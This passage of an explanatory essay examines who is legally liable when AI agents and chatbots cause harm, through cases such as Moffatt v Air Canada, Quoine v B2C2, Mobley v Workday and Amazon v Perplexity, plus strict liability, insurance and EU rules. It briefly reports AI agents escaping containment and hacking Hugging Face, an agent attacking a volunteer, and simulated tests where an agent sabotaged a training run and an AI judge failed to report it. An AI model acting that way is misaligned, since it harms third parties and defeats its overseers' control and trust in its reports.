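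Agency law also assumes that the principal controls the delegate. What Priya's AI agent does depends on the developer's training, a supplier's hidden instructions and her own few sentences about stationery. She gains from its work but shares control of it with two companies whose choices she can't see, so it is less obvious that she alone should pay for the harm.

### Other ways to bring a claim

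Someone who can't use agency law has several alternatives, each with its own burden of proof. The last row describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law.

| Route | What the claimant has to prove | Where software causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The two sides had a contract and the other side broke it | Strangers such as Nadia have no contract |
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, causing foreseeable harm | Nobody may have expected this particular behaviour |
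| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | It is hard to say what counts as a defect in a system that can do almost anything |
| Computer-crime law | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and the claimant lost at least $5,000 | Nobody at the company may have intended it |

Contract law has adapted most easily. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows "electronic agents" to make binding contracts without human review. If Priya's AI agent places 40 orders of $499, her firm will probably have to pay for all of them.

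In negligence cases, the parties usually argue about what the defendant should have foreseen. The Indian Express points out that each publicised break-in by an AI agent makes the next one easier to foresee. Defendants can also blame one another. California's AB 316 bars a company from avoiding liability by blaming the AI, but the company can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the responsibility. A claimant may therefore have to sue the developer, the supplier and the operator together and let them argue over how to divide the liability.

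Product liability became a more promising route for plaintiffs in 2025, when a Florida federal court let such claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. Computer-crime law remains hard to apply because it was written for people who meant to break in. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to the company running it. Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor, thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over break-ins by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI is contesting the claim, so a court may have to settle the question.

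### Must a firm stand by what its chatbot says?

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page on the site that said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

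In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

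The tribunal relied on **negligent misrepresentation**, rather than apparent authority or a finding that the chatbot had made a contract. This claim covers losses that someone suffers by reasonably relying on a careless false statement, so a customer who notices that an answer must be wrong, or who loses nothing by believing it, couldn't recover on the same basis.

The result contrasts with the case of Joseph Pintarich, the Australian taxpayer whose computer-generated letter didn't bind the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. Nobody at Air Canada had decided to offer Moffatt a refund either, but his claim depended on what a customer could reasonably believe.

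Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the dispute. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal don't bind other courts, though Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same conclusion.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract?

B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to buy and sell cryptocurrencies on an exchange that Quoine ran in Singapore. On 19 April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices. The exchange's software then classified some customers' loans as unsafe and bought ether for them at any available price. The only offers left were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoins for one ether, when the going rate was about 0.04.

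In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoins, for roughly 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, that defence works if one side is mistaken about a basic term of the contract and the other side knows it.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), software made the disputed trades, and no human on either side knew about them when they happened. Four of the five judges in the Court of Appeal, Singapore's highest court, therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for when market data ran short, and he hadn't expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. The majority also thought the buyers had misunderstood how the exchange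 would behave rather than the terms of the trades. Quoine lost on the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that a price 250 times the market rate was an error.

The majority's approach suits programs that do exactly what a programmer wrote, as these did, but it works poorly for AI agents. Suppose a supplier lists a $400 chair at $4 by mistake and Priya's agent buys 50. The developer never thought about chairs, and Priya only told the agent to look for bargains. Neither knew of the mistake, although Priya would have noticed it immediately if she had placed the order herself. On the majority's reasoning, a principal could profit from obvious errors as long as her software found them. Mance's test would prevent that, and a court could apply it without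 finding out what anyone was thinking or how any program reached its decision.

### Can a supplier be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used software from the American company Workday, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no human had looked at his application, according to the Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He sued Workday in 2023.

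American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. Agency law fits here because the alleged agent is Workday itself, which, unlike its software, can owe duties and pay damages.

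Mobley's main claim is **disparate impact**, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. It means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. For example, screening out people with gaps in their work history could exclude many who have been ill.

Workday says that its customers control hiring and that its tools assess only job qualifications. Formal authority over hiring, however, can differ from real authority. A recruiter may have the right to consider every applicant, but that right does little for someone whom the software ranks 900th and whose application the recruiter never reads. No court has determined how often this happened.

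In June 2026 Lin let most of the case proceed and allowed people outside California to sue under the state's discrimination law. According to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the screening from its California headquarters, wherever the job is. If that reasoning stands, one state's law could govern decisions that a supplier's software makes across the country.

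More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to stop the other claims from proceeding as class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence. The relevant comparison is how often they do for each group.

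The plaintiffs also have a problem, because Workday says the data they obtained doesn't include applicants' ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, many applicants would have to sue alone, and few could afford an expert to analyse a scoring system over one lost job.

### Does a user's permission cover the user's AI agent?

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log into a shopper's account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it wouldn't allow this. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store.

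An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could block Power Ventures even though users had voluntarily shared their passwords with the company. Under that reasoning, Amazon's refusal would outweigh a customer's permission.

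On 4 August 2026 the same court lifted the ban but did not settle whose permission matters more. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person". The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's theory could make people criminals merely for shopping with an AI browser.

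The ruling depends heavily on how Perplexity built the product. A court might rule differently on an assistant that logged in from its developer's own servers. Whether Priya's agent may visit a website could therefore depend on whether it runs on her laptop or in a supplier's data centre, even though the task and her permission would be the same.

Users may also face more liability than it appears. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. If the user is the one who accesses the store, she is also the one who breaks those terms. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users.

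Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December a judge had removed some of the new claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

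### The responsibility gap

These cases are about who pays, and a court can make a company pay without deciding that anyone there deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody deserves blame for the harm some machines cause. He started from the ordinary idea that we can fairly blame people only for things they could foresee and control. A machine that learns after it leaves the factory follows rules that its maker didn't write and its operator can't predict. If it then hurts someone, neither had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

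The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A person who knows she can't predict what a system will do can test it further, limit its access or leave it switched off. Daniel Tigard similarly argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people can still demand answers and hold others responsible when technology causes harm. On this view, the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software volunteer, is answerable for letting it publish unsupervised, even if he couldn't have guessed what it would write.

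Blaming an organisation for its decision to use a system makes sense when the deployment was careless, but it doesn't completely close the gap in responsibility. Suppose a hospital properly tests and then introduces a system that halves the number of missed cancers, and the system misses a cancer that the old method would have caught. The hospital was right to use the system, so blaming it for doing so seems unfair. The patient can still have a claim to compensation, which is one reason to keep payment separate from blame.

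People may want punishment as well as payment, though. John Danaher worried in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when a robot does harm, people will look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it. They might then punish whoever is nearest, as with the pilots and safety drivers in Elish's crumple zones.

Few recent failures are as blameless as the hospital's. DeBardeleben objects to saying that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking techniques, made it less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. After the agents got out, they kept pursuing the goal they had been given. People made those earlier choices and can be held responsible for them, even if no one knows why an agent took a particular step.

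### Why penalties don't restrain software directly

A lawsuit may persuade the florist chain to supervise its agent, but the agent itself has nothing to lose. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". The prospect of retraining doesn't deter the agent the way the prospect of dismissal can deter an employee.

An agent that can predict harm won't necessarily avoid causing it. It may correctly forecast that loosening a safety check will hide a fault and still loosen it, because it is rewarded for finishing the job. Better forecasting might even help it find a less obvious shortcut.

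We hold manufacturers and airlines responsible for what an autopilot does, rather than trying to deter the autopilot. DeBardeleben accepts the comparison with software agents, as long as liability leads the firm to install a safeguard that stops harmful actions before they happen, such as a separate check before an agent changes important settings.

That check has to be independent. DeBardeleben cites simulated tests by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work shared the objection and didn't report the sabotage. A second model that a firm pays for as a check may therefore have the same fault as the first.

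His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how much human restraint comes from fear of penalties. Robodebt shows that officials who could lose their careers may still act badly. But courts and legislators can use his argument to test any liability rule by asking whether the rule applies to someone who can change the system before the next accident.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to hacking by AI agents. It would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable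 precautions. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

The phrase "had reason to know" matters because without it a developer could avoid liability by not testing what its agents can do. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about the hacking ability it was testing, so the dispute would be over whether its containment was reasonable.

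The word "recklessly" could cause more difficulty. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it, and it isn't clear what that would mean for a program. Hawley's own description applies the word to how a company designs an agent or how a user deploys it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That version makes more sense because a court can examine what the company or user knew.

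The bill wouldn't help Moffatt, Mobley or Nadia, because their cases didn't involve hacking. It was also still a proposal on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. A Senate hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

### What suppliers put in their contracts

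Congress is considering making developers pay for harm caused by their AI, but at least one large AI provider has been moving that cost to its customers. The provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright.

Such a clause binds only the two companies that agreed to it. If a supplier's agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the stranger can still sue the supplier. But if the customer has also promised to cover the supplier's losses, the customer may have to pay, even if it is a small firm that couldn't have prevented the break-in.

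One argument for making customers partly responsible is that they know what their agents are for and which accounts the agents can use, while the developer doesn't. A contract clause that made customers responsible for the instructions and access they chose would encourage them to be careful. Making them responsible for faults in the model's training wouldn't, because they can't inspect or change the training. It would also give the developer less reason to fix those faults.

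### The argument over strict liability

Hawley says AI companies should follow the rule "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill is milder than this rule, since a developer that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing. Under **strict liability**, the developer would have to pay for the harm it caused even if it had been careful.

Jack Nelson, a security executive quoted by the Los Angeles Times, compares a careless AI developer to a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage. The common law is stricter than this comparison suggests, because someone who keeps a tiger must usually pay for the injuries it causes even if they locked the cage securely.

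Steven Shavell gave the main economic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence law encourages people to take care, but not to do the dangerous activity less often. Suppose an AI agent earns its operator $5 per task. Even with every reasonable precaution, one task in 10,000 causes $80,000 of harm to a stranger, an average of $8 per task. Under negligence law, a careful operator pays nothing and keeps going, although the average harm exceeds the earnings. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay for the harm, and so would stop or wait for a safer agent.

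Under strict liability, victims also do not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when the developer holds the logs. They would still have to prove which system caused the harm. That could have been a serious obstacle for RubyGems, which did not know for four months whose agents had attacked it.

The same example can support the case against strict liability. If each task also brings $10 of benefits to people who don't pay for them, such as research that others can use, it is worth $15 in all and causes $8 of harm. Under strict liability, the operator would still stop running the task, because it would receive $5 and pay $8. Developers of general-purpose models also object that, because their products can do almost anything, liability for every harmful use would make them pay for goals that customers chose and access that customers gave.

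It also fails to deter firms that can't pay. An operator with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $2 a task, and it would go on earning its $5. Gabriel Weil (2024) addresses a larger version of this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. No company could pay for the worst disasters, so he proposes extra damages after smaller accidents that show a developer was risking one.

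Strict liability seems easiest to justify when an agent enters the systems of strangers, who gain nothing from it and can do little to protect themselves. It is harder to justify when the victim chose to use the software and understood its faults.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could make the operator with $20,000 take the full risk into account, since an insurer would have to charge it at least $8 a task. Insurers might also require spending limits or independent checks before offering cover, much as they ask shops to fit alarms.

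Some insurers are reluctant to cover harm caused by AI. The Financial Times (2025) reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover* that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary liability cover. But some specialist cover exists. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses when AI tools perform worse than expected.

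Software can be hard to insure because every copy can make the same mistake at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 human drivers because they won't all crash at the same time. If 10,000 firms use the same model and an update makes it delete invoices, they might all claim in the same week. A legislature that made insurance compulsory before insurers could cover so many simultaneous claims might in effect ban smaller operators, who can't set aside enough money to cover the claims themselves.

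### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies a limited form of strict liability to software, including AI systems, by treating it as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale while it still controls the software, for example through updates.

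Companies can't use contract terms to exclude this liability towards injured people, but they do have defences. In many cases a developer can avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, which could matter a good deal for systems that nobody fully understands. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI.

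The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejected or a courier whose account a platform closed. It also wouldn't help Nadia if her shop were in Paris, because false reviews drive away her customers without damaging her property. She would have to rely on national law about false statements or unfair competition, and persuade a court that the rival chain is responsible for what its agent wrote.
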